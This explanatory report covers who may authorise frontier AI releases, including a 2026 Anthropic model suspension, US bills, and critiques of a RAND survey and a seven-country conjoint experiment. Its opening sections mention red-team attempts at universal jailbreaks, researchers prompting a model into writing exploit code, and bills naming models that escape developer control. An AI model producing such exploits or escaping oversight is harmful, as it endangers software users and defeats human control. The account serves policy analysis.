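# Who should authorise the deployment of advanced AI? What surveys and citizen forums have found

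## Who can allow or stop the release of an AI system, and how the public is asked

Authorising the deployment of an AI system means deciding whether people may use it. The decision matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a model that can repair a bank's software may also be able to find ways to break into it. At present, the company that built the model nearly always decides. Governments have begun to claim a say, and reformers have proposed giving one to courts, independent evaluators, international bodies and panels of randomly selected citizens. Any of these would be a deciding body, an institution with the authority to allow or stop a release. Pollsters and political scientists have asked the public which deciding body it prefers, and the answers depend a good deal on how they ask.

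### One release and one suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released one underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, and a small number of partners got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to defend software against attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates and terms. The company had to decide who would get each version and with what safeguards, as well as whether to release the model at all.

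In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Such work counts as pre-deployment review when people outside the company do it before a release. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once, but the company thought it likely that somebody eventually would. It also expected the safeguards to refuse some harmless requests at first, as a company representative told Fortune (2026). More testing could have narrowed both uncertainties, but deciding whether the model's usefulness to millions of people justified the remaining chance of a serious attack would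 still have required a judgement about how much risk to accept.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Kahn (2026), the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models under export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreigners. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

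The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It argued that if Commerce applied this standard across the industry, new releases would more or less stop. Anthropic may well be right about the vulnerabilities, but nearly all the public evidence comes from the company itself, which had a product to defend. By its account, the government's letter gave no specifics and officials offered their evidence only verbally. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff and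 its leadership may have disagreed.

The two sides settled. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

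Only the company and the Commerce Department exercised the power to decide in those three weeks. The British testers had examined the safeguards but had no veto. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Commerce had to rely on trade rules for its authority.

### Who holds the power in late 2026

In the United States, the company still decides whether to release an AI system unless somebody stops it. Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which opens with a refusal to stifle the industry with regulation. Lawyers at Alston & Bird note that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences, preclearance or permits for AI models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes the voluntary process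 that the order sets up instead. The Treasury and two security agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then offer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

The leading companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House on 4 August. The administration does not plan to publish it, Fortune (2026) reported, so the public cannot read the terms on which the government reviews these models. In September the heads of six large technology companies signed a further accord with Trump. It is also voluntary and relies on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

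It is unclear how voluntary this is in practice. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. The request had no legal force, but it was harder to refuse because the Commerce Department had just shut off a competitor's newest product.

The European Union does not require a permit before release. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission and must assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine developers that refuse. Under the Act, these enforcement powers begin in August 2026.

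China comes closer to requiring permission in advance. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. These require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. The Measures do not cover models that a company never offers to the public in mainland China.

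### Three American proposals

Members of Congress have three designs to consider for replacing what was improvised in June. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July. Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a second bill. They had published no text when Stan (2026) summarised its terms from press reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The third design is a draft that Anthropic has been pitching to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays its contents from a Politico report.

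| | House FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders a stop | The Secretary of Commerce | The government, with the extent of its power still under discussion in September | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| On what test | A "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage | Officials judge the model unsafe; no public wording | A foreseeable, imminent risk, with the same two thresholds |
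| When a court comes in | After a final order | After the decision, if the company sues | Before any stop |

Under the House bill, a company would still not need permission to release a model. It would have to publish how it makes that decision, and the largest developers (those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years) would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore give a contractor the same judgement about acceptable risk that Anthropic faced on 9 June. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary would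 then have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would not need that official's agreement.

The danger also has to arise in one of three ways: the model gives help beyond what is publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user. Anthropic's shorter list covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control.

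An emergency order under the House bill comes in two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary may skip both if the danger is too close. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The federal district court in Washington can review only final orders. The judge decides whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is a much easier test for the government to meet than persuading the judge that the model is dangerous.

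The controls in the June suspension lasted 18 days. Under these rules, a provisional order of that length could begin and end without review by a judge, unless the company brought a constitutional claim. Anthropic would have gained a description of the danger, a list of conditions for lifting the order and a right to a hearing. But a Secretary who took the test seriously might never have issued the order, because it is hard to see how a few minor software flaws, if that is what they were, could threaten fifty lives or a billion dollars.

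Under Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, Commerce would have had to go to the judge first, and Fable would have stayed available in the meantime. The House bill may deprive users of a harmless model for weeks while officials and the company argue, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave a dangerous one available until a judge, who is unlikely to be an expert on cyberweapons, is ready to act. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second arrangement because it had just been subject to the first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the company's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

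Both drafts would stop other federal officials from suspending a model on their own authority, and the US House of Representatives bill names the President among them. However, the House bill forbids other routes to suspension only where the official acts, in whole or in substantial part, because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could perhaps still use export controls.

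The Senate draft is the hardest to judge. It would place a duty of care on developers and let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests. That matters nearly as much as who signs the order, because the testers would supply the facts used to decide.

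All three proposals would override some state laws. Under the House bill, states could no longer cite catastrophic risk as grounds for requiring their own approval before a model's release. Obernolte and Trahan floated an earlier version of the bill in June. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that version's override of state laws a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

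None of this is close to becoming law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the Senate talks were at a standstill. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Cruz was by then hoping for common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that would override only the less strict state laws. As of 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final bill.

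### Four things a question can measure

Pollsters could ask Americans whether Fable 5 should have stayed off after the June suspension, which is a question about the course of action (release, restriction, delay or a halt). They could also ask whether the Commerce Secretary was the right person to order the suspension, which is a question about the deciding body. A person's answer to one question doesn't determine their answer to the other. A programmer who wanted Fable 5 back the same evening might still think that such decisions belong to a government. Someone glad to see it gone might be alarmed that a single department could suspend it by letter on a Friday afternoon. In September, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans think AI has been developing "too fast", but this doesn't show whether they would want Congress, the Commerce Department or the companies to slow it down.

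Opinions about a deciding body can also depend on trust or on perceived legitimacy. Trust is the belief that the body is competent and well-intentioned enough to do a task. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that it has the right to decide, so that people should accept its decision even when they dislike it.

People can support an official's power to stop a release without trusting the official. A voter might think the Commerce Secretary should be able to halt a dangerous model, then read that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions in a chip-smuggling case. Lau and colleagues note that his department says it followed proper procedure in that case. The voter might still want the department to be able to stop a release, but say no when asked whether they trust it on AI. A campaigner could quote whichever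 answer suited. Similarly, a person may believe that Anthropic's engineers understand Fable better than any official does, and still hold that a private company has no right to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf. To measure legitimacy, a questioner has to describe a decision the respondent dislikes and ask whether they would accept it anyway.

### Ways of asking

The ordinary opinion poll is the cheapest method. Perhaps a thousand people answer fixed questions in a few minutes, and if they are a sound random sample, the result will usually fall within about three percentage points of what the whole population would have answered. Polls are good at recording what people think now, and at tracking change when pollsters repeat the same wording. They are much worse at showing what people would think if they knew more. Few respondents will have heard of a provisional order, and they can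 approve of every safeguard on the list, even those that could not operate together.

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent chooses between two packages of features, usually several times over. The features vary at random, so one package might combine a federal agency, a 45-day limit and a strict safety test, and another a court, no time limit and a looser test. Because the features vary independently, researchers can compare how often people choose packages with a court and packages with an agency, averaging over the other features. If the shares are 56% and 47%, having a court instead of an agency adds nine points. Researchers use this method to find out whether people care who decides when they can also see what the arrangement would deliver.

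The averages can mislead, however, because they combine how many people prefer an option with how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 40% of respondents always choose the agency. The other 60% mildly prefer a court, but other features also influence them, so they choose the court's package only 55% of the time. The agency then wins 67% of the contests (40 points from its firm supporters and 27 from the rest), although most people would prefer a court if everything else were equal.

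Some researchers instead give people time to learn about an issue before asking their opinion. A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who study an issue and discuss it. In one type, the deliberative poll, participants fill in a questionnaire, read briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts, and then fill in the same questionnaire again. Organisers usually also survey a control group that does not attend. If support for court approval rose from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 43% in the control group, the event would account for about 12 of the 15 points. Organisers cannot easily tell whether the discussion or the briefing papers caused the change, so the result may depend on how the papers were written. The final figures estimate what the public might think after spending a weekend on the subject, which most people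 will never do, rather than what it thinks now.

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and writes its own recommendations. Its members can therefore propose an answer that no questionnaire offered. For instance, they might accept the Secretary's emergency power on condition that a judge reviews every order within ten days. However, an assembly's vote counts are less informative, because assemblies are often small and seldom have a control group, and an 80% vote may partly reflect the organisers' choice of experts or a shared wish to finish with an agreement. Most assemblies only advise, though some reformers would let an assembly make the decision itself.

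In an online consultation, people submit statements and often vote on other people's, and software can then identify the statements that opposing camps both support. Thousands can take part at little cost, and they raise arguments the organisers had not thought of. But where anyone may join, the participants are people who already cared enough to take part or whom a campaign sent. Ten thousand such volunteers are a poorer guide to national opinion than a random sample of one thousand people, and adding another ten thousand volunteers does not help. Organisers can avoid this problem by recruiting a representative group first, so it is worth checking how the participants in any consultation came to take part.

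## The RAND survey on who should run the most capable AI

In March and April 2025, more than a year before the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, the American research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults about the most capable AI systems. Almost four in five thought it important that somebody oversee these systems. When RAND asked whom they would trust to run them, the most common answer was "none of the above". *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a paper for the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, nevertheless concludes that Americans are broadly open to shared and international control. This conclusion is partly right, but it depends on what respondents meant by "none of the above", which RAND did not ask them.

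### The questions and the answers

The respondents belonged to RAND's American Life Panel, whose members take online surveys for $10 to $20 each. RAND now invites people at randomly chosen addresses, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *The RAND American Life Panel* (Pollard and Baird, 2017) describes a panel drawn mostly from random samples, with some members who joined in other ways, such as referrals. RAND weighted the answers to match the adult population on gender, age, race, education, income and household size. This sample is better than those of most online polls, so the wording of the questions is a bigger worry than the choice of people.

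Respondents rated how important it was that AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". The question gave the US government and non-profit organisations as examples of such an entity. About 48% of respondents chose 10, the top of the scale, and 78% chose 6 or higher. Few people would object to a responsible entity checking that something is safe, and the question mentioned no drawback, such as a delayed product. Respondents strongly supported oversight in principle, but this question didn't measure how much inconvenience they would accept for it.

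RAND then asked respondents who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They had to pick one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". Among those who chose a substantive option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

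That majority leaves out everyone who answered "none of the above" and combines two very different arrangements. A public-private partnership could be wholly American. Sargent and colleagues mention one model, a secure computing facility that the government and approved companies run together. One could as easily group that answer with the US government and private firms, as ways of keeping AI in American hands, and the main finding would be quite different.

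### Working through one coefficient

To find out who chose what, the authors used a multinomial logit, a statistical model of choices among several options that have no natural order. The analyst picks one option as the reference category, and the model estimates the odds of choosing each of the others instead of that one. Here the reference is "none of the above": the results have a column for each of the other six answers, and Sargent and colleagues interpret positive coefficients as a tendency to choose something else over it. For a multinational partnership, the equation is:

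ln(probability of "multinational partnership" ÷ probability of "none of the above") = −3.646 + 0.208 × importance of monitoring + 0.162 × importance of US leadership − 0.046 × concern about China + terms for age, income and sex

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, so raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier for the odds. For the monitoring coefficient, 0.208, the multiplier is about 1.23. If two people are alike on everything else in the equation and one rates monitoring a point higher, that person's odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" are about 1.23 times as high. Each further point multiplies the odds by 1.23 again, so a five-point gap multiplies them by about 2.8. If 20 people who rated monitoring 5 chose the partnership for every 40 who chose "none of the above", the ratio among otherwise similar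 people who rated it 10 would be about 57 to 40.

This is an association, so persuading someone that AI needs monitoring might not change whom they trust to run it. The model also does not include education or party affiliation, either of which could influence both answers.

Odds against a reference category are also easy to misread. Germán Rodríguez, who teaches statistics at Princeton, warns in *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients* that an option can have a positive coefficient while the probability of choosing it falls, because another option gains more. Calculating the probabilities requires combining all six equations. The table does this for a woman born between 1965 and 1979 with a household income of $50,000 to $100,000. She gives ratings of 8 for monitoring, US leadership and concern about China, except for the rating named at the top of each column. The figures are calculated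 from the published coefficients and are not shares of the sample.

| Answer | Monitoring 5 | Monitoring 10 | US leadership 5 | US leadership 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 29% | 19% | 36% | 17% |
| Multinational partnership | 22% | 43% | 32% | 34% |
| Public-private partnership | 24% | 18% | 15% | 25% |
| US government | 12% | 14% | 10% | 16% |
| Private firms | 13% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
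| Foreign government or no oversight | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The calculation assumes that the authors coded the ratings from 0 to 10. If they coded them from 1 to 11, some figures change by several points, but the pattern is the same.

As her rating of monitoring rises from 5 to 10, her chance of choosing a multinational partnership roughly doubles. Her chance of choosing a public-private partnership falls even though its coefficient is slightly positive (0.023), a mismatch that Rodríguez describes. Strong support for monitoring is therefore associated with choosing multinational partnerships, not partnerships in general.

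### Wanting American leadership

In the same survey, 72% of respondents rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. Sargent and colleagues call it striking that these respondents still preferred partnerships. But the respondents who preferred partnerships may not be the same people who gave high ratings. The 72% could include most of those who chose the US government or private firms, while many supporters of multinational control could be in the other 28%.

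The regression gives little support to this claim. The more someone valued US leadership, the higher their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", with a coefficient of 0.162. But the coefficient for a foreign government is higher still, at 0.242, and this is unlikely to mean that people who want America to lead want another country to run its AI. All six coefficients are positive, because people who valued US leadership were more likely to pick something other than "none of the above", as the paper notes when discussing these results.

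The last two columns of the table suggest that wanting America to lead neither puts people off shared control nor draws them to it. When the woman's rating of US leadership rises from 5 to 10, her chance of choosing a multinational partnership hardly moves, while her chance of answering "none of the above" drops by half. If she gives any other answer, the probability that it is one of the two partnerships is 73% at the lower rating and 71% at the higher one, with some movement from the multinational kind to the public-private kind.

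Interest in AI may explain part of the pattern. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), an earlier report on the survey, found that people who said they were more familiar with AI also rated US leadership as more important, even after controlling for sex, education and age. People who follow a subject are probably more willing to say who should be in charge of it.

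For concern about China, 72% of respondents also gave at least 6, but this concern goes with a preference for American institutions. Subtracting the coefficient for the US government (0.135) from the one for a multinational partnership (−0.046) compares the two answers directly and gives −0.181 per point of concern. The odds of choosing the partnership rather than the US government are therefore about 60% lower when concern is five points higher.

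Some respondents may have seen no conflict between beating China and sharing control, because a "multinational partnership" could be a group of American allies or a body that includes China. That difference could matter a great deal to an American worried about China. In a seven-country experiment, people in other countries also leaned towards international rules.

### What "none of the above" could mean

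Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one. There is decent evidence for this. RAND's list had no "don't know", and although panel members may skip a question, people who take surveys online almost never do. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans eight policy questions and offered a random half of them "don't know" as an answer. Those without that option skipped a question 10 times out of 19,240. Those with it gave no opinion 15% of the time, and 38.5% of them answered "don't know" about the estate tax. A question about who should operate AI systems that may not exist yet is surely no easier than one about the estate tax, so many people without a view probably chose "none of the above".

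Some of the people who chose that option may still have had views. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, warned that such options can encourage people to skip the effort of working out what they think. Some respondents may also have answered in haste. In a survey on AI that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, inattentive respondents were more likely to choose "none of the above" when asked which technologies use AI, as GovAI's *Appendix C* shows.

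But other respondents may have meant what they said. Zhang and Dafoe also asked how much confidence people had in various bodies to manage AI in the public interest, with "no confidence" and "I don't know" as separate answers. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, 32% had no confidence in the federal government, while 13% didn't know. The figures for the United Nations were nearly the same, and those for technology companies were 20% and 13%. These results are old, and someone with no confidence in the UN may accept Microsoft, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would reject every body on RAND's list. But they show that, for the best-known candidates, distrust was more common than having no opinion.

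RAND's list of possible operators also left out non-profit organisations, although the question about oversight had just suggested one as a responsible entity. A respondent who wanted a non-profit to run the systems had to choose a partnership or "none of the above". That preference would not have been odd, since in the 2019 survey non-governmental scientific organisations scored 1.35 on a confidence scale from 0 to 3, against 1.05 for the federal government. Respondents also had no way to say that such systems should not exist. A person who believed that might well have rated monitoring 10 and then trusted nobody to run them.

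Nevada has counted votes for "none of these candidates" in statewide races since the 1970s. Damore, Waters and Bowler (2011) studied the option's use up to 2010 in *Unhappy, Uninformed, or Uninterested?*. Summarising the findings in the Las Vegas Sun's *Other views*, Damore writes that voters chose it mostly where they knew little about the candidates, as in primaries and nonpartisan races. They also chose it slightly more often for the most powerful offices, which drew the most interest, and the researchers interpret this as protest. A similar mixture, with more ignorance than protest, is the most likely explanation of RAND's result.

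The mix of people who chose "none of the above" also affects how to read the regression, because that answer is the reference category for every coefficient. The 0.208 coefficient compares supporters of multinational control with the undecided if most of that group had no opinion, or with sceptics if many of them distrusted every candidate. Comparisons between two other answers avoid this problem. As support for monitoring rises by five points, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government rise about 1.6-fold, and the odds of choosing one over private firms rise about 4.6-fold. These are the firmest results in the regression, though they too depend on which options the survey offered. The model assumes that adding an option would leave the odds among the existing ones unchanged, as UCLA's *Multinomial logistic regression* explains, but a non-profit operator would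 probably take more support from the partnerships than from private firms.

Counting only people who chose a substantive option also gives extra weight to men and to people with higher incomes. Men's odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" were about 2.6 times women's. For either partnership option, the odds for people with household incomes above $50,000 were more than twice those for people with incomes below $25,000.

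### Running a system and authorising it

RAND asked who should "manage and operate" advanced AI, not who should decide whether it may be used. These can be separate roles, as when an electricity company runs a nuclear reactor and a regulator decides whether it may be switched on. In June 2026 Anthropic operated Fable 5 and the Commerce Department stopped it. Someone who approved of that division of labour could have answered "private firms", "the US government" or "a public-private partnership", depending on whether they were thinking of the company, the government or both.

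Sargent and colleagues deliberately asked who should run AI because they thought people would find this easier to answer than questions about abstract designs for governing it. They also point out that many proposals would control AI by limiting who may operate it. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes the answers hard to apply to any particular proposal. Under "multinational partnership", for instance, they discuss two bodies, only one of which would authorise other people's deployments. That one is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would keep a register of approved operators. The other is a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory that could run the systems itself.

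Small changes in wording can alter the answers. Zhang and Dafoe asked how much people trusted various organisations to develop AI, and separately how much they trusted them to manage its development and use. On a scale from 0 to 3, Microsoft scored 1.40 for developing AI and 1.24 for managing it, and Google scored 1.34 and 1.20. Facebook scored low on both. Neither survey included a question about who should be able to forbid a release.

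RAND's question also measured trust, although the authors often write about legitimacy.

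## The seven-country experiment on how AI should be regulated

Americans who chose partnerships in the RAND survey by Sargent and colleagues may have wanted shared control for its own sake, or they may have expected a partnership to be more careful than a company. The question couldn't separate these motives, because people could choose who would run advanced AI but not what that body would try to achieve. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) described AI regulations to 14,239 people in seven countries, and varied each regulation's purpose independently of who developed it. On average, the purpose affected people's choices about four times as much as whether governments or companies developed the regulation. In China, who developed it mattered more than its purpose.

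### Eight possible proposals

In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited just over 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It drew them from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. These samples are a weaker basis for national estimates than RAND's panel.

Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, with two options for each:

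- **Purpose:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- **Developer of the regulation:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

The proposals varied on three features with two options each, giving eight combinations. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, with the topics in random order. For each pair, they chose one proposal and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

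Before each topic, respondents read a short text on the possible benefits and harms of AI in that area. The workplace text contrasted productivity and growth with lost jobs. The policing text contrasted efficiency and security with bias, over-policing and loss of privacy, and the warfare text contrasted battlefield advantage with arms races and doubts about human responsibility. Everyone read the same text on a given topic, so Lundgren and Tallberg varied the setting but not the size of the risk or benefit. Their results can't show, for example, how opinion would change if the same policing system became twice as dangerous.

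None of the texts mentioned what regulation itself might cost, which probably helped the safety option. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a 2024 experiment in six countries including China and the United States, tested three types of argument and found that in most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support for it the most.

### From choices to an average effect

Because the features are combined at random, proposals that aim at safety are no more likely than others to come from a government or to apply internationally. If people choose them more often, it must be because of that aim.

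Researchers usually express the result as the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the chance that people choose a package when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all the random combinations of those other features.

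Here is an invented example with only two features. Suppose people choose the four possible proposals at these rates:

| Invented rates | Governments develop it | Companies develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at safety | 64% | 52% |
| Aims at innovation | 44% | 40% |

Switching from innovation to safety adds 20 points when governments develop the proposal and 12 points when companies do. If governments and companies each appear half the time, the AMCE of safety is 16 points, the average of the two. The AMCE of government is 8 points, the average of 12 points for safety proposals and 4 points for innovation proposals. But if companies developed three-quarters of the proposals, the AMCE of safety would be 14 points, even if every rate in the table stayed the same. An AMCE therefore depends partly on how often the researchers show each combination.

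The AMCE also understates how often one option beats the other directly, because a safety proposal sometimes faces another safety proposal and one of them has to lose. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the two proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. If we leave those pairs out, an AMCE of 12.5 points means that safety beat innovation by about 61% to 39%. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, objects to the AMCE partly for this kind of reason, that it mixes people's preferences with the effects of how the pairs are made up.

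### What people chose

The table gives the AMCEs in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. A negative number means people leaned towards companies or national regulation.

| | People | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | 14,239 | 12.5 ± 0.9 | 2.9 ± 0.9 | 2.9 ± 0.8 |
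| Brazil | 2,066 | 9.3 ± 1.8 | −2.6 ± 1.8 | 4.6 ± 1.6 |
| China | 2,036 | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 1.5 | −4.0 ± 1.3 |
| Germany | 2,010 | 21.0 ± 1.4 | 5.7 ± 1.5 | 4.2 ± 1.3 |
| India | 2,060 | 3.0 ± 3.2 | 1.6 ± 3.1 | 5.4 ± 2.8 |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 14.2 ± 3.4 | −3.0 ± 3.5 | 7.0 ± 3.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 22.2 ± 2.4 | 5.2 ± 3.0 | 3.4 ± 2.9 |
| United States | 2,012 | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 2.8 ± 1.5 | 0.4 ± 1.3 |
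| Workplace | 14,239 | 12.1 ± 1.4 | 0.6 ± 1.4 | 2.2 ± 1.4 |
| Policing | 14,239 | 11.8 ± 1.4 | 4.6 ± 1.4 | 1.6 ± 1.4 |
| Warfare | 14,239 | 13.7 ± 1.3 | 3.4 ± 1.4 | 5.0 ± 1.3 |

Across all seven countries, safety mattered more than the other two features combined. According to the published model, people chose a national safety regulation developed by companies 53% of the time and an international innovation regulation developed by governments 47%.

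People had slight preferences about who should regulate AI and at what level. In head-to-head comparisons, respondents chose government over companies by roughly 52.5% to 47.5%, and international over national regulation by almost the same margin. Average ratings differed even less, from about 4.5 out of 7 for the least popular of the eight proposals to about 4.8 for the most popular, so people mildly supported all of them, including self-regulation by companies.

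When surveys don't force a choice, people can appear to strongly support every option. Across 47 countries, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found that 76% of people agreed with international regulation of AI, 69% with regulation by government or existing regulators, and 65% with regulation by the industry itself. The options rank in the same order as in the experiment, but a politician could cite any of these figures as a mandate.

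The preference for government also seems to have developed while people took the survey. It was 4.0 points stronger on the second topic people saw than on the first, and 2.9 points stronger on the third. This implies a preference of only about half a point on the first topic, which is probably indistinguishable from zero. The preference for safety didn't clearly change with the order of topics. Perhaps people noticed the purpose immediately but began to think about who was responsible only after several comparisons. If so, many of them had no settled view about who should regulate AI when they started.

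Inattention doesn't explain the small effects. Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction to tick only radio and TikTok in a question about news sources, and 39% of people failed to follow it. The preferences were only slightly stronger among those who followed it.

### Why purpose may have mattered more than authority

These results are evidence that people care more about what regulation does than about who is in charge of it, but they probably exaggerate the difference. Each proposal's description included its purpose, so respondents had to accept that a regulation developed by technology firms would strengthen people's safety. Outside an experiment, many people want a government in charge because they expect companies to cut corners. Lundgren and Tallberg's design removes that reason, so the 2.9 points measure how much people prefer government when they already know what the regulation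 is for.

If respondents had doubted that companies would really pursue safety, government involvement should have raised support more for safety proposals than for innovation proposals. There is a little evidence that it did. The extra increase was 1.3 points in one version of the analysis, which could easily be chance, and 2.3 points in another, which probably wasn't. Most respondents seem to have believed the descriptions they were given.

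The size of an effect also depends on how different the two options are. "People's safety against AI harms" sounds like protection for the respondent, while "technological innovation in AI" is abstract and could mean a better cancer drug or a chatbot the respondent dislikes. The introductory texts described some concrete benefits, but the proposals did not. "Government authorities" is also vague and could mean a parliament, a police ministry or a food inspectorate. A choice between a named company and a named court might well produce an effect larger than 2.9 points.

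### China and the United States

Chinese respondents cared most about who developed the regulation. They preferred government to companies by 10.5 points, the largest such effect in any of the seven countries, and national to international regulation by 4.0 points. Their preference for safety was too small to distinguish from zero. They chose a national regulation aimed at innovation and developed by government 57% of the time, and an international regulation aimed at safety and developed by companies 43% of the time.

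Every country counts about equally in the combined results, and China alone accounts for roughly half of the overall preference for government. In the other six countries, the preference averages about 1.6 points. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to choose against the authorities, although choosing between two imaginary proposals is less sensitive than answering a direct question about the government.

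Americans preferred safety to innovation by 16.8 points and government to the market by 2.8, and had no average preference between national and international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which they describe as favouring innovation, the market and national flexibility, is the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. The evidence on Americans' preferences supports this conclusion for innovation, but only weakly for the market and not for national regulation.

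They also write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety. In India and China, however, the effect falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Both effects meet the standard if every respondent counts equally, but equal weighting would underrepresent Indians with little education. They made up only 5% of the Indian respondents, so Dynata gave some respondents up to 17 times the average weight to represent the country better. The weighted results are less certain, but they depend less on the educated people who join online panels.

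### Which government, and which countries

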